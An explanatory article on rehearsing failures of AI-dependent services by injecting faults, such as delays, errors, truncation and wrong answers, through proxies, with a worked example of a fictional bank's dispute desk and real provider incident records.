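# Injecting AI failures into live exercises: fault injection and degraded stand-in models

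## Exercises, injects and services that depend on AI models

An exercise is a planned rehearsal of a disruption, held to train people or to find weaknesses while the stakes are low. Hospitals rehearse floods, airports rehearse crashes, and banks rehearse the loss of a data centre. An organisation that has built a large language model into its daily work also has to prepare for the model to fail. The model may stop answering or slow down. It may also keep answering at its usual speed but get things wrong, which is harder to notice.

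Staff can rehearse such an event by talking it through together. The organisation can also cause the event under controlled conditions and watch what people and systems do. It might delay or alter the model's responses before they reach the application, or replace the model with a deliberately worse one. Causing the failure in this way draws on emergency planners' exercise formats and vocabulary for running them, and on computer engineers' methods for causing faults on purpose and describing their effects.

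### The ladder of exercises

In the United States, much of the vocabulary comes from the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (HSEEP, 2020), a doctrine for planning and running exercises of every size. It is still in use. In a June 2026 Federal Register notice, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) proposed to keep collecting HSEEP reports and planning forms, and estimated 471 responses from 253 state, local and tribal governments.

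HSEEP distinguishes seven types of exercise. Four are based on discussion: the seminar, the workshop, the tabletop exercise and the game. In the other three (the drill, the functional exercise and the full-scale exercise), participants respond in real time, for instance by opening communications or mobilising staff. The types follow a rough order of complexity, since in the doctrine's preferred approach each exercise builds on the one before and is more complex. This order has five steps if we leave out the workshop, which produces a document such as an operating procedure, and the game, in which teams make decisions under set rules.

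A seminar is mostly lecture. In a tabletop exercise, participants discuss how they would respond to a scenario without touching a running system, and the *CTEP Exercise Planner Handbook* (2023), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), rules out deploying any equipment. *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), written for the US standards institute NIST, gives two to eight hours as the usual length of a tabletop for operational staff. A drill checks a single function against a fixed standard, such as how fast a team can restore a backup. A functional exercise puts managers and their staff under real-time pressure for several hours to several days, but the movement of people and equipment is usually simulated. A full-scale exercise actually moves people and equipment, often involves several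 agencies, and has participants act "as if a real incident had occurred", according to FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*. British planners use a looser term, live play, which in the UK Resilience Academy's *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2024) covers everything from small, regular drills to large multi-agency events.

The ladder ranks exercises by how much the participants actually do. The cause of the emergency is usually fictional at every level, because creating a real one, such as a flood in a hospital, would be too harmful. Software is unusual because an organisation can often cause the failure it fears on a small scale and then switch it off.

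### Injects that report a failure and injects that cause one

In HSEEP, an inject is an event that control staff introduce to a player to drive play, speaking for a person or agency outside the exercise. Planners script injects in a master scenario events list, a timeline whose entries give the scenario time, sender, recipient, message and expected response. If players miss an expected step, controllers can release a contingency inject to give them another chance at the objective.

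The doctrine uses "inject" only for operations-based play, but others use the word more broadly. Grance and colleagues have the tabletop facilitator inject questions from a prepared guide, and in the CISA handbook the facilitator decides who gets a message or a problem to solve. In the broad sense, an inject is any information or event that the organisers introduce to move an exercise along.

The form of an inject depends on the type of exercise. A seminar has no injects, only the presenter's examples. In a tabletop, the facilitator reads out a problem or hands it over on paper. A drill may need only one inject, the signal to begin. In a functional exercise, injects arrive as a stream of calls and emails from a simulation cell, a room of controllers who play everyone who is absent. A full-scale exercise adds things the players can see and touch. HSEEP mentions smoke machines and mannequins,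 and actors carry cards listing the symptoms they are to show.

Most of these injects report a failure without causing one. For example, in the *MSEL Inject Form* (2015) from PBCHERC, a US healthcare coalition, a controller telephones, says "This is an exercise", and reports that wind and rain have damaged the emergency operations centre. The controller then tells the recipient to move staff and equipment to the backup site, and ends the call by repeating that this is an exercise.

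A planner can write the same sort of script for an AI model, in which a controller phones the duty manager to report that the model is giving wrong answers. But the call tells the manager what is wrong, whereas in a real event somebody must first notice that something is off and then believe it. The call also bypasses the software, so the exercise cannot test whether wrong answers would set off an alarm or trigger an automatic switch to a backup.

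HSEEP calls for planners to mark exercise messages clearly as such, and the UK Resilience Academy explains that outsiders might otherwise mistake an inject for a real event. This rule is hard to apply when the inject is a wrong answer from a model. Labelling the answer "exercise" would reveal the test to the people who are supposed to catch the error, but leaving it unlabelled may mislead a customer.

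### Fault, error and failure

Engineers of dependable systems distinguish between "fault", "error" and "failure", which are almost interchangeable in everyday speech. Their definitions largely follow *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, published by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues in 2004. A fault is the cause, an error is the wrong internal state it produces, and a failure is wrong service that a user can see. Suppose a clerk mistypes an exchange rate in a table. The mistyped rate is a fault, and it lies dormant until a program reads it and computes a wrong balance. The wrong balance is an error. If it appears on a customer's screen, the service has failed. Many errors never cause a failure, because a later step overwrites the bad value or a check catches it.

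Avižienis and colleagues count any period of incorrect service as an outage, including but not limited to a complete absence of service. By that standard, a model that misinforms customers all afternoon has an outage lasting the whole afternoon, even if it answers every request. Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish failures that a system signals to its users, for example with an error message, from failures that it does not signal. A fluent wrong answer is an unsignalled failure, which is much of the reason why a rehearsal that starts from an announced failure leaves out the hard part, noticing that something is wrong.

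Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose to observe the response. Much of it is software testing, which studies how a program behaves and doesn't require anyone to respond to an alarm. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) presents LLMFI, a tool that injects faults into a running language model. The user writes a configuration file, and three components then determine the type of fault, where in the model it occurs and when. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) compares two ways of planting bugs in the code of OpenStack, a cloud-computing platform. A conventional tool follows fixed rules, while a language model can rewrite several related statements to suit their context. The language model sometimes replaces more of the program than is useful, and the paper concludes that broader changes "are not necessarily better".

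### How a live exercise differs from a test, a red team and an evaluation

For Grance and colleagues a test uses measurable criteria to check whether an IT system works in its operational environment, and one of their examples is cutting the power to a component. An exercise, in their scheme, checks people and plans, by discussion or in a simulated environment, and they expressly keep it away from the systems that the organisation uses every day. A live exercise with injected faults straddles that line. It borrows the real or nearly real system from the test, and it keeps the people from the exercise. The organisers want to know whether the alert fired, as a tester would. They also want to know whether the person who received it took it seriously, whom that person called, and whether anyone on duty had the authority to turn the model off. (Operators who experiment with faults in running software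 speak of chaos engineering, which may or may not involve a team's response.)

The UK Resilience Academy describes red teaming as the independent use of structured and critical thinking to improve a decision or a product. It explicitly distinguishes red teaming from exercising, although a red team can play the opponent in an exercise. In AI, the term usually means searching for ways to cause a failure, such as a request that gets round a model's safeguards. Once organisers know how to produce a failure, they can start an exercise with it to see what happens next.

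In a model evaluation, the model answers a set of questions and the evaluator counts how many it gets right. The score helps a buyer choose between models and may show that a new version is worse than the old one. It does not measure how long a bank's staff would take to notice such a decline during a busy week.

### The chain behind an AI-dependent service

The "AI" that a customer uses is usually a chain of separate parts, which different companies may run. The customer uses an application, such as a chat window on a bank's website. The application sends its requests to a gateway, software that holds the access keys, counts usage and chooses which model to call. The gateway passes each request to the provider's interface, where an outside company accepts requests and returns responses. The model runs behind this interface. It may request tools, which are other programs that look up a record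 or issue a payment, and human reviewers may check some of the output. Simpler services have no gateway, and some organisations run the model themselves.

A failure can spread along a chain of services. Avižienis and colleagues describe how one component's failure reaches the next as an external fault, which may cause an error there. This continues until some part of the chain stops it or someone outside the system receives incorrect service. For example, if an overloaded provider responds late, the gateway may wait so long that the application times out and shows the customer an error message.

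The same account suggests why fault injection can be simple. A component receives only what arrives at its interface with its neighbour. Organisers can therefore use a proxy, software that sits between an application and a model and can pass, delay, drop or change traffic. If the proxy holds back a response for 30 seconds, the application faces much the same delay as if the provider were overloaded. Organisers still have to choose the right place in the chain, because a fault injected at the application leaves everything before it untested.

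Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence, where the acceptance may be unthinking or even unwilling. The less a system can tolerate a supplier's failures, the more it trusts that supplier. An organisation with no fallback for its model trusts the provider heavily in this sense, regardless of its risk policy.

### An invented example: a bank's dispute desk

This example uses a fictional bank and invented figures. The bank's dispute desk deals with customers who object to a card payment. It handles 12,000 conversations over a 12-hour day, and each one needs four calls to a language model from an outside provider. The first call sorts the complaint by type, the second identifies the payment and has a tool look it up, the third applies the bank's rules and proposes an outcome, and the fourth drafts the reply. Staff review a sample of the conversations.

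That makes 1,000 conversations and 4,000 model calls an hour, or 48,000 calls a day. If one response in 100 is faulty and faults are independent, the probability that all four responses in a conversation are sound is 0.99⁴, or about 96.1%. Roughly 470 conversations a day would then contain at least one faulty response.

Suppose the bank gives customers 120 days to dispute a payment, and the model's replies to some of them begin to state the limit as 60 days. The replies arrive on time and read well, but some customers with valid claims give up. The bank could rehearse this failure at any rung of the ladder, and on the upper three it can either tell participants about the failure or cause it.

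| Rung | What the staff do | An inject that reports the failure | An inject that causes the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seminar | Hear how the desk works and who is responsible for each part | None; the speaker may describe the case | None |
| Tabletop | Discuss who would stop the model and what to tell customers | The facilitator reads out three complaints about a 60-day limit | None, since nothing happens to a running system |
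| Drill | The duty engineer moves conversations from the model to a staff queue, with ten minutes to do it | A controller phones the engineer and starts the clock | On a test copy of the desk, a proxy changes 120 to 60 until the engineer acts |
| Functional | Managers, lawyers and engineers run the response in real time, but the extra staff exist only on paper | Controllers phone as customers and as the provider, and send invented complaint figures | The team watches a test copy of the desk that really does quote the wrong limit |
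| Full-scale | Staff take over the conversations, supervisors call in colleagues, and a team prepares corrections | The same messages in greater number, with actors as customers | The wrong limit appears in conversations with actors or, under much stricter safeguards, in a few real ones |

The choice of inject determines when the response starts. If a controller phones to report the failure, the response starts with the call, but if the organisers cause the failure, it starts only when somebody notices, which can take a while. Suppose the wrong limit turns up in one conversation in 100, and reviewers read one in 50, picked at random. The desk then misinforms ten customers an hour, but a bad conversation reaches a reviewer only about once every five hours. On roughly one day in eleven, the reviewers would see none of the day's 120 bad conversations.

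## Which AI failures to reproduce, and how to specify them

The 60-day limit is only one of the failures the bank could rehearse. Its model could also return nothing, cut off its replies halfway or take a minute over each one, and staff would have to respond differently to each failure. The organisers therefore need a fault model, a written specification of which faults to reproduce, how often, for how long and in what pattern. "The model gives bad answers for an afternoon" is too vague, because two engineers could build quite different exercises from it, and the bank could not repeat either one a year later to see whether its staff had improved.

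### Four classes of fault

Distributed-systems engineers commonly sort faults by what the caller receives. After a crash, the component stops responding. With an omission, some responses, or parts of them, never arrive. A timing fault is a response that arrives too late or, rarely, too early. A value fault is a response that arrives on time and in the right form but has the wrong content. Each of these is a failure of the provider's service that becomes a fault for the application that depends on it, and a proxy can imitate any of them.

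When a language model crashes, the caller usually receives an error code. HTTP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, attaches a three-digit status code to every response. A code of 200 means success, 500 or above means a server error, and 429 means the caller has exceeded its rate limit, the number of requests it may send in a given time. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) reviewed 156 severe incidents on a Microsoft model-serving platform. The code was 500 in 115 of them and 429 in five.

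A caller who receives a 429 should normally slow down, whereas repeated 500s are a reason to switch to a backup, but the code can be wrong. On 2 June 2026, a configuration change at OpenAI overloaded shared infrastructure, including a system that the rate limiter needed. The company's coding tool, Codex, then mistakenly rejected requests with a 429 (OpenAI, 2026). An engineer who believed the code would have searched for excess traffic that did not exist. The same change also delayed responses from one of OpenAI's APIs and stopped some people from logging in to ChatGPT, so one cause produced different types of fault in different products.

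Omissions include empty replies and replies that stop mid-sentence. OECD's *Major Outage Disrupts Anthropic's Claude AI Services* (2026) lists blank responses among the symptoms of an outage on 23 June 2026. A blank reply can be harder for an application to handle than an error code, because it may arrive with an HTTP status of 200 and look like a success.

Specifying a timing fault takes more than one number, because a language model sends its output in tokens (words or pieces of words) and many applications display them as they arrive. The organisers can delay the first token, lengthen the gaps between tokens, or do both. On the platform that Ranganathan and colleagues studied, half of all requests received their first token within about 0.1 seconds, so even a five-second delay would be far outside normal behaviour there. They also describe long requests that the front end reported as timed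 out, although the model later finished them successfully. The timing fault at the model was an omission for the caller, so a specification has to state where in the chain the fault occurs as well as its class.

Value faults range from obviously garbled output to a fluent sentence with one wrong number. A format check can catch garbled output, but catching the wrong number requires a person or program that knows the right one.

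### Three overlapping bugs in August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* is an unusually detailed account of value faults in a commercial service. It covers several weeks in August and September 2025 when the company's Claude models gave worse answers than they should have.

The first bug began on 5 August, when some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for a forthcoming version able to read much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, had at least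 one message misrouted.

A second bug began on 25 August, when some servers were misconfigured. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so the answer to an English question might have Thai characters in the middle. The third bug came from a rewrite of the code that picks each token. The rewrite removed an old workaround that had been hiding a flaw in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. The flaw sometimes excluded the most probable token. Whether this happened depended on unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were switched on, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

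Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, it did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. It deployed the routing fix on 4 September, 30 days after the bug appeared. Its evaluations had missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. This is Anthropic's account of its own mistakes, and outsiders cannot check the percentages, but the company has little reason to exaggerate how long it took to notice. A customer who cannot see the servers could easily take longer to notice a similar fault.

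### Six further settings

After choosing a class of fault, organisers still have at least six settings to specify. One is the rate, or the share of traffic affected, which means little unless they say what they are counting. For example, Anthropic's routing bug can be described as affecting 0.8% of requests or 30% of Claude Code users.

Onset is how a fault reaches its full rate. On 14 July 2026, a routing change concentrated ChatGPT's web traffic on too few servers, and users saw errors and timeouts for about 40 minutes until OpenAI reversed the change (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic's routing bug, by contrast, stayed at a low level for 24 days before it jumped. A slow onset is harder to detect, because an alarm that compares today with last week will eventually have the degraded service as its baseline.

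Persistence is how long a fault lasts and whether it stops and returns. On 23 July 2026, botched network maintenance at an infrastructure provider disrupted OpenAI's services. They initially recovered at 11:16 a.m. Pacific time, but the provider's automatic defences against denial-of-service attacks then disrupted them again, and OpenAI (2026) puts full recovery at about 2:26 p.m. OpenAI also reports that a bad configuration update caused two separate periods of errors on another occasion. An exercise can include a false recovery to test whether the team stands down too early.

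Stickiness is the tendency of a fault to keep affecting the same user or session after it first occurs, and correlation is how much different customers, models or providers fail together. Detectability describes which of the organisation's existing signals should change, such as the status code, the delay or the result of a format check. In some cases, only the meaning of the text may change. In about 74% of the Microsoft incidents, automatic alarms went off before any customer complained. Ranganathan and colleagues found that low traffic, loose thresholds and missing measurements had delayed detection in some of the others.

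### What stickiness does to the dispute desk

With four calls per conversation, independent faults at Anthropic's lower rate of 0.8% would affect 1 − 0.992⁴, or 3.2%, of the dispute desk's conversations. At the higher rate of 16%, they would affect 50.2%. If routing is fully sticky, all four calls go to the same server, so the shares are 0.8% and 16%.

| Per hour, with 1,000 conversations and 4,000 calls | 0.8% of calls faulty | 16% of calls faulty |
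|---|---|---|
| Faulty calls | 32 | 640 |
| Conversations affected if faults are independent | 32 | 502 |
| Conversations affected if routing is fully sticky | 8 | 160 |
| Faulty calls per affected conversation, independent | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Faulty calls per affected conversation, fully sticky | 4 | 4 |

Independent and sticky faults produce the same number of faulty calls but spread them differently across customers. With independent faults at the higher rate, half the desk's customers meet a problem, usually in one step out of four, and a later step may correct it. With sticky faults, most customers notice nothing, but a minority get a conversation that is bad throughout.

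Stickiness also changes how many affected conversations the reviewers see. They read one conversation in 50. Over a 12-hour day at a 0.8% fault rate, they would see seven or eight affected conversations if faults were independent. If faults were sticky, they would see about two, and none on one day in seven, although a conversation with four degraded steps should be easier to recognise. Anthropic said only that follow-up messages were "likely" to reach the same wrong server, so its incident fell somewhere between these extremes.

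### When several providers fail on the same day

A common precaution is to keep a second provider in reserve, but on Thursday, 3 September 2026, three providers had trouble at the same time. Grok failed first or nearly first. Its outage began at 13:30 UTC, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026), which cites the status page of Grok's developer, SpaceXAI. *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the company's incident record lists a duration of three hours and 37 minutes. Anthropic announced elevated errors at 13:26 and dated the end of the impact to 16:16, according to status entries copied in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). Its models recovered at different times, and by 15:25 only two were still affected. OpenAI's notice for ChatGPT and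 Codex ran from 14:58 to 16:55 (Pulsetic, *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex*, 2026).

Based on these times, the three services' incidents overlapped for 78 minutes. Ticong gives 93 minutes because it starts OpenAI's incident at 14:43. Both figures may be too high, since OpenAI had applied a fix by 15:50 and was only monitoring the recovery after that.

Nobody has shown that the outages had a common cause. SpaceXAI, which leases capacity to Anthropic, blamed an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to "compute partners", but Engadget reported that Anthropic had not said whether the two incidents were related. An OpenAI spokesperson cited a routing error. For a bank that had planned to switch from one provider to another, the timing of the outages would have mattered more than their causes, but the effect would also have depended on which service it switched to. Notebookcheck's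 *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* lists 15 ChatGPT components and four Codex components in OpenAI's notice, but does not mention the programming interface (API) that a bank's software would call. A desk that fell back from Claude to OpenAI's API might have been able to keep working that afternoon.

In *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) examined older data, the status reports of OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI up to August 2024. They saw no correlation between providers and suggested using one as a backup for another. In their counts, however, ChatGPT had an outage on seven of the 29 days when Claude had one (24%), compared with about 11% of all days. Seven is a small number, and both services failed more often on weekdays, which could account for some of the difference.

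Chu and colleagues also found that the median time to resolve an incident was 1.23 hours for OpenAI's API and 0.77 hours for Anthropic's, and that over 90% of incidents at each provider ended within ten hours. The median gap between incidents was about two days for each API. Failures were most frequent between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time.

These figures are now out of date. Ookla, which owns the outage-reporting site Downdetector, counted the days on which a service drew more than ten times its usual number of user complaints. Across four AI services, such days rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, and Claude accounted for 39 of them, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* (2026). Complaints are a rough measure, because they also reflect how many people use a service and for what. The providers' own figures also show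 disruption, though less of it recently. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) reports availability of about 99.05% for Claude's API over the 90 days to late April, or some 20 hours of disruption. By early September the 90-day figure had improved to 99.5%, or about 11 hours, while Notebookcheck found 99.94% for OpenAI's APIs. Individual incidents can still last about as long as before. One that affected many Claude models on 23 November lasted 78 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026).

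### Are refusals and changed defaults faults?

Suppose a customer asks the dispute desk for a shopkeeper's home address and the model declines to give it. The service is correct, because the bank never wanted the model to provide the address. If the model declined a valid dispute in the same words, that would be a value fault. Organisers who want to inject a refusal must therefore specify both the request and the reply. A correct refusal can still be worth including in an exercise, since the bank's software might misread it and close the case.

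A changed default setting is a harder case, and Claude Code had one in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a run of complaints to three separate changes.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before answering, from high to medium. Some users had been waiting so long that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the model was slightly less intelligent and much faster at medium effort, and a message in the program explained the change. Users complained that the assistant had become less capable, yet most left the setting unchanged, even after Anthropic made it easier to find. The company reversed the change on 7 April and called its original decision the wrong trade-off.

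A change made on 26 March was meant to save computation by discarding the model's earlier reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program kept discarding it at every later turn. The model continued with less and less record of why it had done things, and users saw it forget, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and engineers needed over a week to find the cause. They fixed the bug on 10 April.

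The third change, on 16 April, was an instruction to limit final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more, and text between tool calls to 25 words. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. One evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

The lost reasoning was plainly a fault because the program did something its designers had not intended, whereas the lower effort setting worked as they intended. Avižienis and colleagues say a service can fail either because it departs from its specification or because the specification is inadequate. That still leaves open whose needs the specification should meet. If the bank requires its desk to settle 95 out of 100 test disputes correctly and a new default lowers the number to 90, the bank has a fault, whatever the provider intended. A firm that cared mainly about speed might welcome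 the same change.

The practical approach is to judge faults against the steady state of the organisation's service, meaning its measured normal behaviour, with a tolerance set beforehand. The specification should still record whether the provider intended the change, because that affects the remedy. A customer may be able to reverse a changed default, but has to wait for the provider to fix a bug. Exposure also depends on where in the chain the change occurs. None of the three changes affected Anthropic's API, so a bank whose own application called the model directly would have avoided all of them.

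### Calibrating the settings

The organisation's own gateway logs are usually the best source for realistic settings, because they can record how often calls failed, with which error codes and for how long. Public records can fill some gaps. Based on the durations in Chu and colleagues and in recent status entries, one to three hours is a reasonable length for an ordinary outage and ten hours for a severe one. The Microsoft data suggest a mix of error codes, mostly 500, although they come from one platform and leave out minor incidents.

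Availability percentages are more easily misread. ChatGPT's 99.64% availability over 90 days equals 467 minutes of downtime. But OpenAI's method, as Chu and colleagues described it, counts a minute of partial outage as 0.3 of a minute. If OpenAI still does this, the same percentage could mean just under eight hours in which most users had no service, or about 26 hours in which a smaller group had none. An organiser who knows only the percentage cannot tell which of these to rehearse.

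Incident records contain almost no plausible wrong answers. Ranganathan and colleagues attribute about five of their 156 incidents to invalid output, and their examples are encoding and decoding errors, which a program can detect. Plausible wrong answers may still be common, because incident records include only what an alarm or a person noticed, and the faults that are hardest to notice are the most likely to be missing. Explanations are also scarce. Only about 6% of the reports that Chu and colleagues collected included a postmortem.

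Even a well-documented rate may not transfer to another customer. Misrouting affected up to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own service, but the share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. These figures count misrouted requests, and Anthropic did not say how much worse the answers to them were. Organisers can avoid guessing how often a value fault occurs in real life by running it at several rates and recording the lowest one at which staff notice it.

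### A complete specification

The following specification is for a functional exercise on a test copy of the dispute desk, with 1,000 scripted conversations an hour. The third call in each conversation returns the time limit that the reply then quotes. The last column shows what comes from an incident and what the bank chose.

| Setting | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Steady state | At least 99.9% of replies give the limit as 120 days | The bank's own (invented) measurements |
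| Place | Between the application and the gateway, on the third call | The desk applies the bank's rules there |
| Class and content | Value fault: "120 days" becomes "60 days" and nothing else changes | Chosen; no public record gives a rate for such an error |
| Rate | 0.8% of conversations, later 16% | Misrouted Sonnet 4 requests in August 2025 |
| Onset | Lower rate from 09:00, jump to the higher rate at 13:00 | Same incident, with 24 days compressed into four hours |
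| Persistence | Until 16:00, with a break from 15:00 to 15:20 | False recovery, as at OpenAI on 23 July 2026; length chosen |
| Stickiness | A customer who gets the wrong limit once gets it all day | An extreme version of Anthropic's sticky routing |
| Correlation | The backup model works normally | Chosen; a second run can remove the backup, as on 3 September 2026 |
| Detectability | Status 200, normal delay, valid format; only the content is wrong | Chosen to test the reviewers |
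| End | 16:00, or at once if a wrong limit reaches a real customer | An abort criterion, fixed in advance |

The organisers can work out beforehand what the reviewers are likely to see. Between 09:00 and 13:00 the desk produces 32 bad conversations. Reviewers read one in 50 conversations, so there is a 52% chance that they see none of the bad ones. If nobody raises the alarm that morning, the organisers can therefore conclude little about the reviewers' skill. After 13:00 the reviewers see a bad conversation about every 19 minutes. By 15:00 the desk has produced another 320, and the chance that the reviewers have seen none of these is about one in 640. If nobody has raised the alarm by then, the organisers should ask whether the reviewers compare time limits with the rulebook at all.

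## Proxies that delay, drop or rewrite model responses

The specification for the dispute desk places the fault between the application and the gateway, where a proxy can handle every request and response. The provider's service stays as it is, and the bank often needs to change only one setting in its application.

### From request to altered response

The organisers first redirect the application's traffic. The easiest way is to change the base URL, the web address to which the application sends its model requests. Developers using AgentBreak, a proxy for testing AI agents (programs in which a model chooses and carries out steps), replace the provider's address with one on their own machine. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) describes other methods for agents that browse the web. Some programs accept a proxy address from the operating system's settings, and firewall rules can redirect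 all the traffic on a machine. Kara and colleagues left firewall rules out of their experiments because they also redirect traffic from every other application on the machine.

A proxy that intercepts traffic meant for another address has to get past encryption. The proxy in *WAREX* holds one encrypted connection to the agent and another to the server, and reads the traffic in between. This works only if the agent's machine trusts the proxy's certificate, but some applications accept only the provider's certificate.

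The proxy then checks each request against a rule, such as "third call only", and draws a random number to decide whether to inject a fault. It can return an error code without calling the real model, but it usually creates a wrong answer by altering a correct one. MCP-Injector, the proxy in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026), sits between agents and tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting the two. It likewise produces delays, lost responses and error messages on the request side, and changes content after the real response has come back.

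In pseudocode, a proxy for the dispute desk could look like this:

```
for each request from the desk:
    if the request does not match the rule:
        return the real response
    draw = hash(secret seed, customer number)    # from 0 to 1
    if draw >= the rate set for this time of day:
        return the real response
    if the fault is an error code:
        log the request and the error
        return the error
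    original = the real response
    altered  = change(original)
    log original and altered under a new ID
    return altered
```

The desk's specification calls for sticky faults, which recur for the same customers. The draw therefore comes from a hash function, which turns each customer number into a number that looks random but is the same every time. A fresh random number for each request would make the faults independent. When the rate rises from 0.8% to 16% at 13:00, every customer who got the wrong limit in the morning will still get it in the afternoon.

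The proxy itself can disturb the service. Kara and colleagues measured about 10% more delay with their proxy in place, but no loss in the agents' accuracy. To check for such effects, Iannillo and colleagues ran each task without the proxy, with a proxy that changed nothing, and with faults. The bank should measure its steady state with the proxy running, or it may mistake the proxy's delay for an effect of the fault.

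### Where the fault enters

A fault tests only what lies between the point of injection and the person who might notice it.

| Point of injection | What it can reproduce | What it cannot reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Slow or lost connections | Wrong words or a chosen error code, because the traffic is encrypted |
| HTTP client, the code in the application that sends requests | Timeouts, errors and wrong content, exactly as the application would meet them | Faults in the gateway or the real connection; each application needs its own change |
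| Gateway | Errors, delays and wrong content for every application that uses it | A failure of the gateway itself |
| Tool interface | A sound model working from a wrong or missing tool result | A model that goes wrong although its inputs are right |
| Retrieval store, the documents the application searches for passages to give the model | Outdated or false source text | Late or missing model responses; faults confined to a random share of calls |
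| Reviewer's screen | A wrong answer in front of the person who should catch it | Anything the software would do about it, since the fault arrives after the software has finished |

Many research tools inject faults at several of these points. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) wraps the model calls, tool calls and messages between agents inside an existing program, while *AgentCheck* (2026) changes only what tools return. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) mentions AgentChaos, which modifies model API responses, and MAS-FIRE, which covers faulty messages between agents. *WAREX* injects faults close to what the reviewer sees on screen. It can delay a web page's scripts so that buttons appear broken or missing, without changing the site itself.

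All of these points are outside the model. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) flips two bits in a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and the damage persists through every later call in the run. A proxy that chooses at random for each request whether to inject a fault would instead spread its errors across the run. A sticky rule, which keeps a fault in place across requests, comes closer, but it produces only the wrong answers that the organisers thought of.

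### Error codes, delays and damaged responses

Dev Proxy, a Microsoft tool for developers, can inject faults ranging from simple errors to wrong content. According to Microsoft's *Plugin architecture*, it intercepts requests to a list of addresses and passes them through plugins in the order listed in its configuration file. A plugin can act before the request goes out, when the response arrives, or after the application has received it.

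Error codes are the easiest fault to produce. Microsoft's *GenericRandomErrorPlugin* picks an error from a file and by default fails 50% of requests, which suits a developer who wants to see an error soon but is far too high for a realistic exercise. It can attach a "Retry-After" value, the number of seconds the caller should wait. Microsoft's *Dev Proxy v1.0 with new features for building robust AI-powered apps* (2025) describes another plugin that counts tokens and starts refusing requests once the application has used up its allowance. This plugin is better for rehearsing rate limits because the refusals arrive when the desk is busy and stop when it slows down.

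Delays are almost as simple. Dev Proxy holds back each response for a random time within a set range. Until January 2026, its configuration rules capped the range at ten seconds, although the code had no such limit. Microsoft's *Dev Proxy v2.1 with configuration hot reload and stdio proxying* (2026) announced the removal of the cap. Version 2.1 also restarts the proxy whenever someone saves a new configuration, so an organiser can change the settings partway through a session.

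The length of the delay is a poor predictor of its total effect. Seyedghorban and colleagues added one second to a single model call in ChatDev, a system in which several agents write software together. The average run took 48 seconds longer, and the median run 14 seconds longer. Some of the increase may be chance, since the same task can unfold differently from run to run, but the same delay added only about one second in a simple two-agent workflow.

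To truncate a response, the organisers have to decide where to cut it and what reason to give for the model stopping, which a provider's response normally includes in a separate field. If the proxy removes the second half of an answer but leaves the field at "finished", the application will probably accept the fragment. If the proxy sets the field to show that the model reached its length limit, the application may ask for the rest.

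Applications often request model responses in JSON, a text format with named fields that a program can read. A malformed response may be invalid JSON, which most programs will reject at once, or valid JSON that violates the schema by having the wrong fields or types. For example, it might contain the number 120 where the desk needs the text "120 days". The desk might then crash, or it might give a customer the limit as "120" without the unit.

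AgentBreak's *Scenarios Reference* lists both kinds among its eight faults. The others are HTTP errors, delays, timeouts (for tools only), empty responses, oversized responses and wrong content. Testers can apply a fault to every matching request, a random share, or a regular burst, such as two consecutive requests out of every five, and can limit it to one model or one tool. The published filters do not include customers or conversations, so AgentBreak would need changes to run the desk's sticky fault.

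AgentBreak also scores the agent's response, starting from 100, but its documentation is inconsistent about how. Its package page says the score depends on what the agent does after a fault, not on whether faults happen, whereas AgentBreak's *How It Works* deducts three points for every injected fault. At that rate, 34 faults would remove 102 points however the agent behaved, although the package page also awards five points for each recovery. Scores are therefore comparable only between runs with similar numbers of faults. The scoring is designed around retries and loops, and no published rule rewards an agent or a person for noticing a wrong answer.

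### Three ways to make an answer wrong

The most predictable method is a fixed substitution, such as replacing "120 days" with "60 days". It takes almost no effort, and the organisers know exactly what changed. But it depends on exact wording. A rule that matches "120 days" misses "four months", and a rule that is too broad and matches any "120" will also turn a £120 refund into a £60 one.

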